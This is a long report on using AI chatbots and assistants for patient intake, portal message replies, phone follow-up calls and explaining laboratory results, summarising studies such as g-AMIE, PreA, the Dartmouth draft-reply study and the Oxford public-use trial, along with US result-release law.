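Actors played the patients in 60 written scenarios, communicating by text. They played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 doctors early in independent practice, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians were also barred from giving advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had produced them.

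| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Red-flag items covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |

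The rule went against how doctors usually work. Medical schools often teach students to form a diagnosis as they take the history, and practicing doctors are used to telling patients what they think. In a scenario about epilepsy medicine in pregnancy, one doctor promised blood tests to adjust the dose before the reviewer had seen the case. Nobody had trained the clinicians to work this way, so their scores are poor evidence of how well they take histories in a clinic. Each scenario also had ten red-flag items, more than a competent clinician would normally ask about, so a score of 64.2% doesn't mean that g-AMIE missed a third of the dangers.

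Individual advice is also hard to recognise. Three raters who labelled an earlier set of conversations turn by turn agreed 80% of the time. For the results in the table, one evaluator judged each consultation. In one scenario, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which some clinicians would call advice and others history-taking. A clinic that adopts the rule will need to include examples like this in its instructions.

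Notes from all three groups contained errors. Vedadi and colleagues put the rate of invented or misremembered details at 12.5% for g-AMIE, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the doctors. In one case, g-AMIE's note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, reasoning that would have seemed sound to a doctor who read only the note.

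Reviewing doctors generally corrected invented details, but their edits did not improve care overall. The edits lowered the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 21.7% of scenarios and raised it in only 6.7%. Independent evaluators thought 43.3% of the patient messages had not received the right edits. Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. Alphabet funded this work too, and employed all its authors. The design looks promising, but it has not yet been tested with patients who are ill.

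### A randomised trial in China

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that did have a comparison group. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that questions patients before they see a specialist. It randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The researchers froze the software before enrolling anyone, so every patient who used it had the same version. Participants were 20 to 80 years old and able to communicate by mobile phone, and the trial excluded people with psychological disorders.

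*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI intake, reports results for 2,069 patients. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the PreA chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. Those who used it rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among those who did not, and found the doctor more attentive.

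The doctor therefore saved about 76 seconds per patient, but the patient spent longer in total. A specialist who sees 60 people in a day would save about an hour and a quarter. A practice with 20-minute appointments can't assume that it would save the same share of its time, because the Chinese consultations were much shorter.

The comparison was also weak. Specialists found PreA's reports more helpful than control reports that contained only the patient's age and sex, and a paper questionnaire might have produced some of the same benefit. PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the time saved may have come partly from doctors accepting those suggestions. The main outcomes were consultation length, coordination of care and ease of communication, which don't show whether the diagnoses were right or the patients recovered.

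Other evidence is more limited. The same review mentions a small, non-randomised study of Spine-GPT that reported more complete histories. *Transforming Health Care Through Chatbots for Medical History-Taking and Future Directions*, a systematic review of studies up to July 2024, covers feasibility, acceptance and usability. Those outcomes can help a clinic judge whether patients will use a chatbot but are of little use in judging whether it is safe.

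### Whether the system may name possible diagnoses

AMIE gave its list to the patient, g-AMIE kept its list for a doctor, and PreA put its suggestions in the specialist's report.

Giving the patient an answer has some advantages. Doctors in Boston said patients who had used AMIE arrived with a more coherent account than people who had searched their symptoms online. A patient who gets no answer may also turn to a consumer chatbot, as with test results.

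A list of seven possible causes for one complaint will usually include six that the patient doesn't have. According to TechTarget, one Boston doctor reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a type of blood cancer. That patient could talk to a supervisor as soon as the chat ended, but a patient at an ordinary clinic could wait five days to discuss the possibility of lymphoma. Unless a clinic can offer that conversation promptly, it should withhold the list until a clinician has reviewed it. In California, showing patients an unreviewed list will be hard to defend once AB 1979 takes effect.

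The list of suggested diagnoses can also mislead the doctor. Supervisors in the Boston study worried about anchoring, in which a clinician fixes on an early suggestion and stops looking for others. A clinic could reduce the risk by showing the patient's account first and the list on a separate page.

A ban on individual advice needs an exception for emergencies. Read literally, Vedadi and colleagues' definition of such advice would cover "go to the emergency department now", because it is a recommendation fitted to the patient. Under the ban, a patient with crushing chest pain could finish the questionnaire and then wait for a message until a doctor reviews the case that evening. The clinic's doctors should write the emergency instructions in advance. In an emergency, the system should give those instructions, stop the interview and alert a named person.

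### Who reads the summary, and when

Getting AMIE's transcripts to doctors took extra work because AMIE ran outside the hospital's record system. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it to the doctor. When a trainee saw the patient, the trainee received the transcript but the supervising doctor did not. Some doctors complained that the transcripts arrived outside the time they set aside for preparation, so they had to review the same patient more than once.

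When nobody reads what a patient told the chatbot, the failure is easy to miss because the patient believes the clinic already knows. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot on Monday that her leg is swollen and sore, and her appointment is on Friday. If nobody reads the transcript before then, a possible blood clot goes untreated for four days. If the transcript is still unread at the visit, she may not mention the leg again because she has already reported it.

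Clinics therefore need someone to see any red flag within minutes, at whatever hour the patient types it. The doctor should read the full summary during normal preparation for the visit. If a clinic can't staff the urgent checks at night, it should close the chatbot overnight or limit it to a fixed questionnaire that opens with emergency instructions.

The doctor also needs the transcript. A summary is quicker to read, but the doctor can't tell from it what was left out, as the gallbladder case shows. Few doctors will read every line of the transcript, so it would help if each important statement in the summary linked to the patient's own words.

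### Patients who write little, or in another language

The Boston results come from patients who were well placed to use a chatbot. To take part, patients needed English recorded as their primary language, a patient portal account and a computer, because the monitoring arrangement ruled out phones. They received $25, later raised to $50. About half were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in that period. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to report.

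An AI intake system can ask for missing information, but it can't do much with answers like "not really" and "same as before". The Amazon benchmark found this weakness with terse patients. Futurism's *Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI* describes a study in JAMA Network Open in which 21 language models failed more than 80% of the time on ambiguous symptoms and settled too early on a single answer. They failed 40% of the time on more straightforward cases that included examination findings and laboratory results. Some patients will also withhold information on purpose. Fewer than half of the patients in Boston felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential.

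An intake summary can make missing answers look reassuring. If a patient skips the question about chest pain and the summary says "no chest pain reported", the doctor may assume that the patient denied it. The software should record "no answer" separately from "answered no", and should mark anything it didn't ask about.

Language problems can go unnoticed in the same way. A patient writing in a second language may choose "tired" because she doesn't know the word for breathless. The model then turns her answer into fluent English, and the doctor sees a clear account of tiredness. Neither Google study tested intake in a language other than English. A clinic that offers intake in other languages should test each one separately, keep the original words beside the translation and offer patients an interpreter.

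Staff can help some of these patients use the system, as they did in one group of the PreA trial. When a patient gives up or gives one-word answers, a nurse should take the history by phone before the visit.

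## Asking and answering follow-up questions

After a visit, many patients write or ring with questions about their new tablets or instructions. The word "clarification" is used for two different tasks. The system may ask the patient for facts missing from a message, or the patient may ask the system what an instruction or message means.

### When clarification becomes advice

Asking for a missing fact is usually routine. A clinician who receives "the cream isn't working" needs to know which cream, and software can ask. *AI could help patients ask better questions of their care teams* (2024) describes a proposal by researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to ask such questions before the patient sends the message, so that it arrives complete. Delegating this step is fairly safe because the software only asks questions and a clinician still answers the patient. The risk rises when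 the system also ends the questioning and books a visit for next week, because that involves a judgment, as in intake, that the symptom can wait.

Explaining an instruction is routine when the explanation would be the same for everyone given that instruction. For example, "Does 'nothing to drink' include water?" has one answer for a given procedure, which the clinic can write in advance. But a patient who asks "I had a coffee at six, can I still come?" needs a decision about their own case, so a system that answers is giving advice.

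Few patient questions are general. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a language model classified 149 of 163 patient questions (91.4%) as needing information from that patient's record, such as a scan or past treatment. Looking up a record doesn't always take clinical judgement, but if the classification is right, a chatbot without access to the record could properly answer only about one question in twelve.

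### Draft replies that answer too soon

A Dartmouth study that Connecticut Public covered in August 2026 shows what happens when a model gives an answer where it should ask a question. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected more than 146,000 primary care conversations from a hospital's portal, each with a patient's message and a clinician's written reply. They used 144,000 for training and drew their test messages from the rest. The hospital sent none of the AI drafts to patients.

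The team tested six models. Three were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and the others were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. To protect privacy, the team gave these larger models only 100 partly artificial messages. Connecticut Public reports that all six models trained on the patient conversations, but the paper describes this training only for the small ones.

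For comparison, the team had three sets of human replies:

- 300 that clinicians had actually sent through the portal
- 300 that four experienced nurses wrote for the study, with ample time
- 100 that a primary care doctor wrote for the partly artificial messages, also with ample time

Software then sorted the sentences of every reply by purpose, such as asking about symptoms or explaining a cause. The table gives averages across the three sets. The last column shows results for the small models after the team trained them to include the kinds of content clinicians value.

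| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Small models, plain prompt | Small models, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| A question about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A medical plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

Dartmouth gives an example of a question that a draft left out. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. A physician deleted that suggestion and asked whether she could be pregnant.

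Seegmiller and colleagues counted how often the models' drafts contained an assessment or a plan, but did not check whether each one was wrong. They warn that this habit can lead to over-diagnosis and over-treatment. News coverage went further and said that the models over-diagnosed and over-treated. The gap between the drafts and clinicians' replies is still striking, because even in the replies they actually sent, clinicians offered an assessment only 38% of the time and a plan 27% of the time.

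The models mostly missed questions that belong in an ideal reply but that busy clinicians seldom write. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 79% of replies to the partly artificial messages and 23% of the nurses' replies, but in only 5% of the replies they had actually sent. The doctor and nurses filled in a form with a separate box for each kind of question, and were asked what they would write with unlimited time. Clinicians may also have asked some of the questions in a later phone call, since 58% of the replies they sent dealt with coordinating care, for example by promising to get back in touch.

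After training on the 144,000 real conversations, the small models still asked about symptoms in only 2% of replies, which matters to any clinic that plans to train a model on its own old messages. The models improved after the team made two versions of each example reply, one with useful content added and one with it removed, and trained them to prefer the fuller version.

Larger models needed only a better prompt to ask about symptoms much as doctors do. The team scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the doctor in asking about symptoms. When told simply to reply as the patient's doctor, Claude scored 0.49, GPT-OSS 0.42 and Gemini 0.16. When the prompt listed follow-up questions among the things a good reply may contain, the scores rose to 0.87, 0.80 and 0.71. Clinicians compared with one another scored 0.80. Scores for questions about medicines improved less, and the best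 model reached 0.43, compared with 0.53 for clinicians. A match means only that both replies asked about the same broad topic, so a model could score well with a poor question.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that models skip questions because training teaches them to continue a text in the most probable way, which means building on what it contains without accounting for missing information. A message about nausea and a reflux drug naturally leads to a reply about nausea and reflux drugs. But a more detailed prompt produced many more questions, so part of the problem must lie in how developers set up the task.

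The drafts were modestly more empathetic, meaning that more of them contained a sentence of sympathy, thanks or encouragement. The software that classified the sentences could not measure whether reading them would have made patients feel better.

Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing a draft would save. They split the clinician's reply into sentences and counted those the draft already covered, those the clinician would have to add, and the sentences in the draft that the clinician would delete. From these counts they calculated precision (the share of the draft worth keeping) and recall (the share of the clinician's reply already in the draft), and combined the two into a single score. The best models would save about a quarter of the editing. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save 24%, so there may be no draft that suits everyone.

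Results also vary between products. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages. They preferred the drafts from two models that the institution managed itself over Epic's, mainly because those drafts were more complete and empathetic. They still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations.

### Why people did worse than the chatbot alone

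A clinician who reads an AI's draft reply may notice that a question is missing. When the reply goes straight to the patient, the patient has to supply the relevant facts and work out what to do with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do both.

The Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, and imagined having it at home. They then named the conditions it might be and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions. The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o,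 Llama 3, Command R+ or a group that used whatever they normally would, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those using one.

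The gap was smaller in choosing what to do, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as people without a chatbot. Both groups of people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even participants who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would often have made the wrong choice.

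Because participants left out details, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they were given the whole scenario. Many participants then failed to identify the relevant condition among the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and the conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often.

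The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in just seven of those. Some errors came from the models. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

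The team then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that relies on simulated patients, including Amazon's benchmark of patient-facing agents. A clinic should watch people of different ages and reading levels use its system before patients rely on it.

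However, Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill, and a patient in pain might describe symptoms in more detail or in less. The chatbots were also general-purpose, with no access to a medical record and no instructions to take a history.

### What newer models do

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that are newer than GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The tests, run in July 2026, used four scripted patients who each began with a vague message. One wrote, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning." Later messages revealed that this patient had diabetes, had skipped insulin and was breathing abnormally, which could mean diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication.

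In 9 of 12 conversations, the models, given no special instructions, offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three first replies included questions about long-term illness or regular medicines, and OpenAI's model suggested bland foods such as toast and bananas. The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions.

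Hua and colleagues then gave each model a short instruction with four steps:

1. Ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the problem is.
2. If the patient mentions a risky plan, such as sleeping it off, say plainly whether it is safe.
3. Recommend the right level of care, without sending everyone to the emergency department.
4. When advising care, write a short summary that the patient can read to a clinician.

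After that, none of the 12 conversations opened with self-care advice, and 10 contained a summary for the clinician, compared with none before. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines at the start. The test was small, with one run of each case per model and setting. It shows that a prompt can change the order of a conversation without ensuring that the model asks the decisive question.

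A patient's wording can also still sway newer models. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models change their recommendations when the patient's text varies in clinically unimportant ways. Hua and colleagues report that in the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, the advice in a borderline case was much more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family played down the symptoms.

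Hua and colleagues used scripts and a simulated patient, so their work can't show whether people in 2026 benefit more from a chatbot than the Oxford participants did in 2024. Google's AMIE, which was built to take histories, questioned real patients competently, though a doctor watched each conversation. A clinic that puts a general model on its portal with a one-line prompt shouldn't expect the same competence.

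### When the patient interrupts a phone call

Patients can also cut the system off on the telephone. *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026) examines what gets lost when they do. Most of the team work for Ufonia, which makes Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients.

In many phone assistants, one program turns the patient's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. If the patient interrupts, the assistant stops talking, and the language model may receive only the part of its reply that the patient heard. It then has to detect that something important was left out and go back to it.

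Ellis and colleagues ran 1,360 simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery. They tested four general models in an example assistant, so the results don't show how often Dora fails. In some calls, the simulated patient interrupted a question about eye redness. In others, the patient interrupted an answer about light sensitivity, which included advice on when to seek help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four models tested, read each transcript and recorded a failure if the assistant never fully asked the question or left out any point the answer should contain. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two people who checked 60 calls of each type.

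Without interruptions, the models rarely failed. The table shows how often they failed after one.

| Interruption | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient says "no" before the redness question ends | 40% | 83% | 77% | 37% |
| Patient raises another symptom during the redness question | 0% | 23% | 50% | 30% |
| Patient says "okay, thanks" partway through the advice | 23% | 73% | 100% | 83% |
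| Patient asks something else partway through the advice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

It is dangerous when a patient says "no" before the assistant has finished asking a question, such as whether they have a red eye. The patient may have only guessed at the question, but the assistant moves on as though they had denied the symptom.

The bottom row is the worst case but also the rarest. Ellis and colleagues reviewed 35 real calls made by a working assistant and found 27 interruptions at moments that mattered for safety. The patient cut in to change the subject or correct the assistant in only three of these. In 17, the patient responded to the first part of a longer statement as if it were finished, much as in the "okay, thanks" calls. Patients who politely respond too early may therefore miss more advice overall than patients who change the subject, because they are more common. The scoring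 was strict, though, since missing one point counted as a failure even if the assistant had given the most important warning.

Telling the assistant to resume after an interruption barely helped in the worst case. Three of the models still failed every time, and the fourth failed in 90% of calls. When the patient said "sorry to interrupt" before mentioning another symptom, Gemini's failure rate on the redness question fell from 67% to zero, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60% to 77%. Ellis and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tested, a separate checklist outside the language model that keeps each question or piece of advice open until the assistant has finished it. In the meantime, a clinic can send every patient the full advice in writing after the call.

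UC San Diego Health uses AI calls for a narrower purpose, to help patients get ready for a colonoscopy or an EGD (an examination of the gullet and stomach with a camera). The system uses details from each patient's Epic record to go through their preparation, medicines and practical arrangements. Staff can review the outcome of each call, and nurses ring patients who need more specific information. Shannon Brown, a nursing executive there, says missed appointments and late cancellations fell quickly in a small pilot, but the health system's account gives no figures.

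This division of labour is sensible because the clinic has already decided what patients should do, and the assistant mainly has to tell them. It is most likely to fail with instructions about medicines. A patient who should have stopped a blood thinner may say "okay, thanks" before the assistant gets to that instruction, or may mention having taken it that morning. The assistant should ask patients to repeat back any instruction about medicines, and transfer them to a nurse if they have already failed to follow one.

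### "Should I take tonight's dose?"

Suppose a woman writes to her clinic, "Still dizzy on the new tablets, should I take tonight's dose?" She wants a yes or no, but her message leaves out several facts the clinic needs to answer her.

| Missing fact | Where to find it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which tablets, what dose and since when | The record, checked with the patient | Another blood pressure tablet could make her faint, but missing an epilepsy tablet could bring on a seizure |
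| Whether she has fainted, fallen, or had chest pain, trouble speaking or weakness on one side | The patient | Any of these may signal an emergency |
| What she means by "dizzy" | The patient | A spinning room and feeling faint on standing have different causes |
| What she has actually taken | The patient | She may have missed a dose or doubled one |
| Other medicines and illnesses, and possible pregnancy | The record and the patient | They may explain the dizziness or change the safe answer |
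| Whom she has already told | The record and the patient | "Still" suggests an earlier report, and someone may have given her instructions |

The system may ask for any of these facts, but it should not ask for them all at once, because a dizzy patient may not get through twelve questions. Seegmiller and colleagues show two clinicians' replies to a patient who complained of weakness. One asked seven questions, including whether the patient had checked their blood pressure at home, and the other asked twelve, several of them about the stomach. Both asked about changes in medicines.

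The system should ask the emergency question first, in words the clinic's doctors have approved. If she answers yes, it gives the emergency instructions and alerts someone. If she answers no, it can ask which tablets she means, when she last took one, and whether the room spins or she feels faint when she stands. It might then ask for a blood pressure reading, if she has a monitor, and what else she takes, including over-the-counter medicines. The clinic should make the questions about medicines compulsory, since the models in both the Dartmouth study and Hua and colleagues' test were poor at generating them.

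Once the system has her answers, it must stop before commenting on the dose. It can't tell her to take the tablet, skip it or halve it, because each would be a decision about her treatment. It also shouldn't say that dizziness is common in the first weeks and usually passes, because although that may be true of the drug, she would reasonably read it as a yes.

The one exception is when the prescriber has left an instruction such as "if you feel faint on standing, leave out the evening tablet and ring us". The system may repeat it word for word to a patient who reports exactly that symptom. If she instead says the room is spinning, the instruction doesn't clearly apply, and a clinician has to decide.

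If the system says nothing, she will still have to decide what to do about the dose at bedtime. The system should tell her plainly that it can't answer her question about the dose, and send her answers to a nurse or pharmacist, marked with the time the dose is due. If nobody at the clinic can reply before then, it should tell her so immediately and give her the number of an out-of-hours service that can.

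## Delivering laboratory results

An American clinic usually can't hold a laboratory result until a nurse is available, the way it can with a question about tonight's dose, because federal law entitles the patient to the result as soon as it is ready. The clinic still decides who explains the result, how soon, and how much software may do before a clinician has reviewed it.

### Immediate release and its exceptions

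The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which means interfering with access to electronic health information. Its regulations have applied since April 2021. Before then, patients often couldn't see laboratory or imaging results until a clinician had reviewed them (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026, *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*). Regulators indicated that a general policy of withholding results would probably count as blocking, even if no clinician had seen them yet. Many organisations responded by releasing all results immediately.

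The American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking* lists nine exceptions to the information-blocking rules. One allows a delay to prevent harm, but it is narrow. According to *FAQ Topics* (2021) from ASTP/ONC, the federal office that wrote the regulations, a clinic can't hold all routine results for several days so that doctors can check them first. The ordering clinician has to decide, for one patient and one test, that withholding the result would substantially reduce a risk to somebody's life or physical safety, and ordinary distress isn't enough. The clinician can decide this when ordering the test, since she already knows what results could come back.

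A patient can also ask for a delay. ASTP/ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2022) states that honouring such a request is unlikely to be a violation if the delay lasts no longer than the patient wanted, such as three days or until the clinician has reviewed the result. This option is more useful for most clinics, because it doesn't require anyone to be in danger and the clinic only has to ask the patient when the doctor orders the test. Few clinics seem to ask. Richwine and colleagues found that only 28% of patients with recent results remembered being offered a choice about seeing results before a clinician could discuss them.

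Patients differ in how they want their results released. In *Patient experiences with hereditary cancer genetic test result release*, 74% of 153 people who had genetic tests for cancer risk chose immediate release, and 26% chose to have a provider release the result. Only 11% of the people invited completed the survey, so the split may not hold elsewhere, but the group that chose a provider is large enough that clinics should take its preference into account.

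Three states delay some results by law.

| State | Results covered | When the patient may see them electronically |
|---|---|---|
| California | Positive HIV tests, signs of hepatitis infection, results showing drug abuse, and tissue or imaging results that reveal new or returning cancer | After a health professional has discussed the result with the patient aloud, if the patient wants it electronically and the professional considers that appropriate |
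| Kentucky | Pathology and radiology reports reasonably likely to show cancer, and tests that could reveal genetic markers | After 72 hours, or earlier if the provider releases them |
| Texas | Much the same as Kentucky | From the third day after the result is final |

The California rule is in the state's Health and Safety Code and the Kentucky rule is in *Kentucky Revised Statutes § 333.152*, both as reproduced by FindLaw. A physician told Texas Standard that California sets no maximum delay. Colorado nearly became the fourth state with such a rule. Its bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026), would have held cancer results for three business days, and it passed the Senate 29 to 5. Lisa Frizell, one of its sponsors, told CBS News that doctors shouldn't have to "race against the clock" to reach a patient before the results appear in the portal.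 A House committee shelved the bill on May 8, according to FastDemocracy's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026).

These laws affect what a portal assistant may do, even though they don't mention AI. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 922* defines electronic means to include patient portals and health apps. If a patient asks whether her biopsy is back and the assistant summarises the report, the clinic has released the result early. The safest arrangement is to give the assistant no access to delayed results, since a model that has processed a report may indirectly reveal its contents.

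The Texas law allows telephone calls at any time so that doctors can break bad news themselves, but the analysis doesn't mention automated callers. A clinic could therefore have software call a patient about a tumour on the first day without obviously breaking the rule, though this would defeat the rule's purpose. California's wording is tighter because it requires a health care professional to have the conversation.

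Federal policy is mostly moving towards more openness. A proposal open for comment until February 2026 would leave fewer grounds for refusing access to records, according to the law firm McDermott. Scripps News' *Getting your medical records could soon be faster under new HIPAA rule* (2026) reports another federal rule that speeds up access. Clinics should plan on patients seeing most results first.

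### Who sees results first, and what they understand

In *Patient Viewing and Comprehension of Immediately Released Test Results*, Lindenfeld and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,982 responses to a 2024 national US survey from adults who had been offered online access to their records and had taken a medical test in the past year. Of these adults, 68.6% had looked at a result before hearing from a clinician. Among those early viewers, 34.9% said they understood very well what the result showed and what it meant for their care, 31.7% said they understood it well, 26.8% fairly well and 6.6% poorly.

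Richwine and colleagues used the same survey but included patients who had not been offered online access, which lowers the share of early viewers to 58%. The share was 76% among people who had used their portal in the past year. Only 27% of the households approached completed the survey, though both teams weighted the answers to match the population.

The first set of figures implies that about 23% of adults with access and a recent test saw a result early and understood it no better than fairly well. That is roughly 40 million people. The true number who misunderstood could be higher or lower, because respondents rated their own understanding and nobody checked it. Someone who has misread a result may sincerely report understanding it very well.

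Among early viewers, 77% of those most confident with technology said they understood their results well or very well, versus 53% of the least confident. By comparison, 89% of patients said their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly during visits.

Healio's *Most patients prefer receiving immediate test results through electronic portals* (2023) reports a survey in which 95.7% of respondents preferred to see a result immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed it, as did 95.3% of those who had received abnormal results. Only 7.5% were more worried after looking, though worry was more common when the result was abnormal.

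An AI draft that needs a doctor's approval may be excellent, but it doesn't help a patient who opens the portal at nine in the evening, before the doctor has approved it. At that hour, she can get an unreviewed explanation from the clinic's AI, one from a consumer chatbot, or none. Even a mediocre explanation looks attractive compared with none.

The comparison holds only if the explanation doesn't make the patient less likely to seek help. A worried patient with no explanation will probably ring the clinic, so a falsely reassuring explanation is worse than none. A clinic can also prepare some explanations before the result exists. The doctor can tell the patient at the visit what the test might show, and the portal can attach a standard paragraph about what the test measures.

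### Why a laboratory flag is a poor sorting rule

If a clinic let software explain every result inside the laboratory's reference range and sent every flagged result to a clinician, it would overload its clinicians with results from healthy people and still miss some patients who are ill.

A laboratory usually sets the reference range to contain the middle 95% of values from healthy people. A healthy person therefore has a 5% chance of a flag on any one test. If a patient has 20 tests and the results are independent of one another, the chance that all 20 fall inside the range is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

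0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

If each laboratory test flags 5% of healthy people, independently of the other tests, a clinic that ran 20 tests on each of 100 healthy patients would flag at least one result for about 64 of them and send those patients to a doctor. With 10 tests per patient the number would be about 40, and with 30 it would be about 79.

The true share is lower because the tests on a real panel aren't independent. Some results rise and fall together, which concentrates the flags in fewer patients. The portal showed two abnormal values for Judith Miller, a high carbon dioxide and a low anion gap, but they may have been a single finding. Laboratories calculate the gap by subtracting chloride and carbon dioxide (mostly bicarbonate) from sodium, so a higher carbon dioxide lowers the gap, and a doctor would see the two results as one small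 oddity.

The opposite error, treating a result as harmless because it is in range, is more dangerous. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) uses reference ranges of 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL for men and 0.5 to 1.1 mg/dL for women. Suppose a patient's creatinine rises from 0.7 to 1.1 mg/dL. Both values are in range for either sex, but the increase is 57%. A rise of 50% or more within a week meets the standard definition of acute kidney injury. The same rise over a year would be less urgent but would still need an explanation.

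Many laboratories also report an estimated filtration rate, calculated from creatinine, age and sex, which sometimes reveals the change. On the 2021 equation that US laboratories commonly use, the rise in creatinine would lower a 60-year-old woman's estimated rate from about 99 to 58, just below the usual cut-off of 60. For a man of the same age, the rate would fall from about 105 to 77 and would not be flagged.

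A better rule is to compare the new value with the patient's previous ones and check whether the difference exceeds normal variation. If a person's creatinine varies by about 5% from day to day and the laboratory's measurement by about 3%, the combined variation is the square root of 5² + 3², or 5.8%. Two results have to differ by about 2.8 times that, or 16%, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and a 57% rise is far above that threshold.

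Software can calculate how much a result has changed since the patient's earlier tests more reliably than a hurried doctor scrolling through old results, but the calculation doesn't explain the change. The patient may have started a new drug or been dehydrated on the morning of the test. The doctors' written rule for each test should therefore include a limit on change as well as a range, and the software should send a doctor any result that falls outside the range or has changed by more than the limit.

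### Stanford's drafting tool

In *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (2025), Armitage describes a tool that Stanford Health Care in California built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a result arrives, the tool drafts an explanation in plain language, and a physician reads it, edits it if necessary and sends it to the patient. Physicians don't have to use the draft. Ten primary care physicians tried the tool for a month, and 24 then used a revised version for two months.

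Shah, Nair and colleagues studied a larger pilot between January and March 2025 (*Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, 2025). The hospital had chosen the model because it was fast, followed instructions closely and wrote comments that resembled a clinician's. The stated reasons don't include a measured advantage in accuracy.

Of the 244 clinicians who used the tool at least once, 93 answered a survey.

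| Statement | Share of the 93 who agreed |
|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 84.9% |
| I expect to use it long term | 82.8% |
| It is useful for laboratory results | 72.0% |
| It gives higher-quality explanations | 72.0% |
| It makes me more efficient | 71.0% |
| I use it frequently | 58.1% |
| It is ready for broad use | 53.8% |
| I feel motivated to send comments more often | 41.9% |

People who gave up on the tool after one attempt were probably less likely to reply, so these figures probably reflect mainly the opinions of its regular users. Even in this group, only slightly more than half thought the tool was ready for broad use.

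The written comments explain some of the hesitation. Of 16 comments about accuracy, 13 were negative, as were six of the 11 about completeness. One clinician wrote that laboratory results needed more work, with "some labs not addressed or incorrectly addressed". Another found that the tool skipped important tests for no apparent reason. A third objected to drafts that described a result as common for the patient's age. Several wanted the tool to have access to recent visit notes, which would show why the doctor had ordered the test.

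Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the doctor has to compare the draft with the full list of results to notice that one is missing. Before the doctor opens the draft, ordinary software could compare it with the results and list any flagged values or large changes it leaves out.

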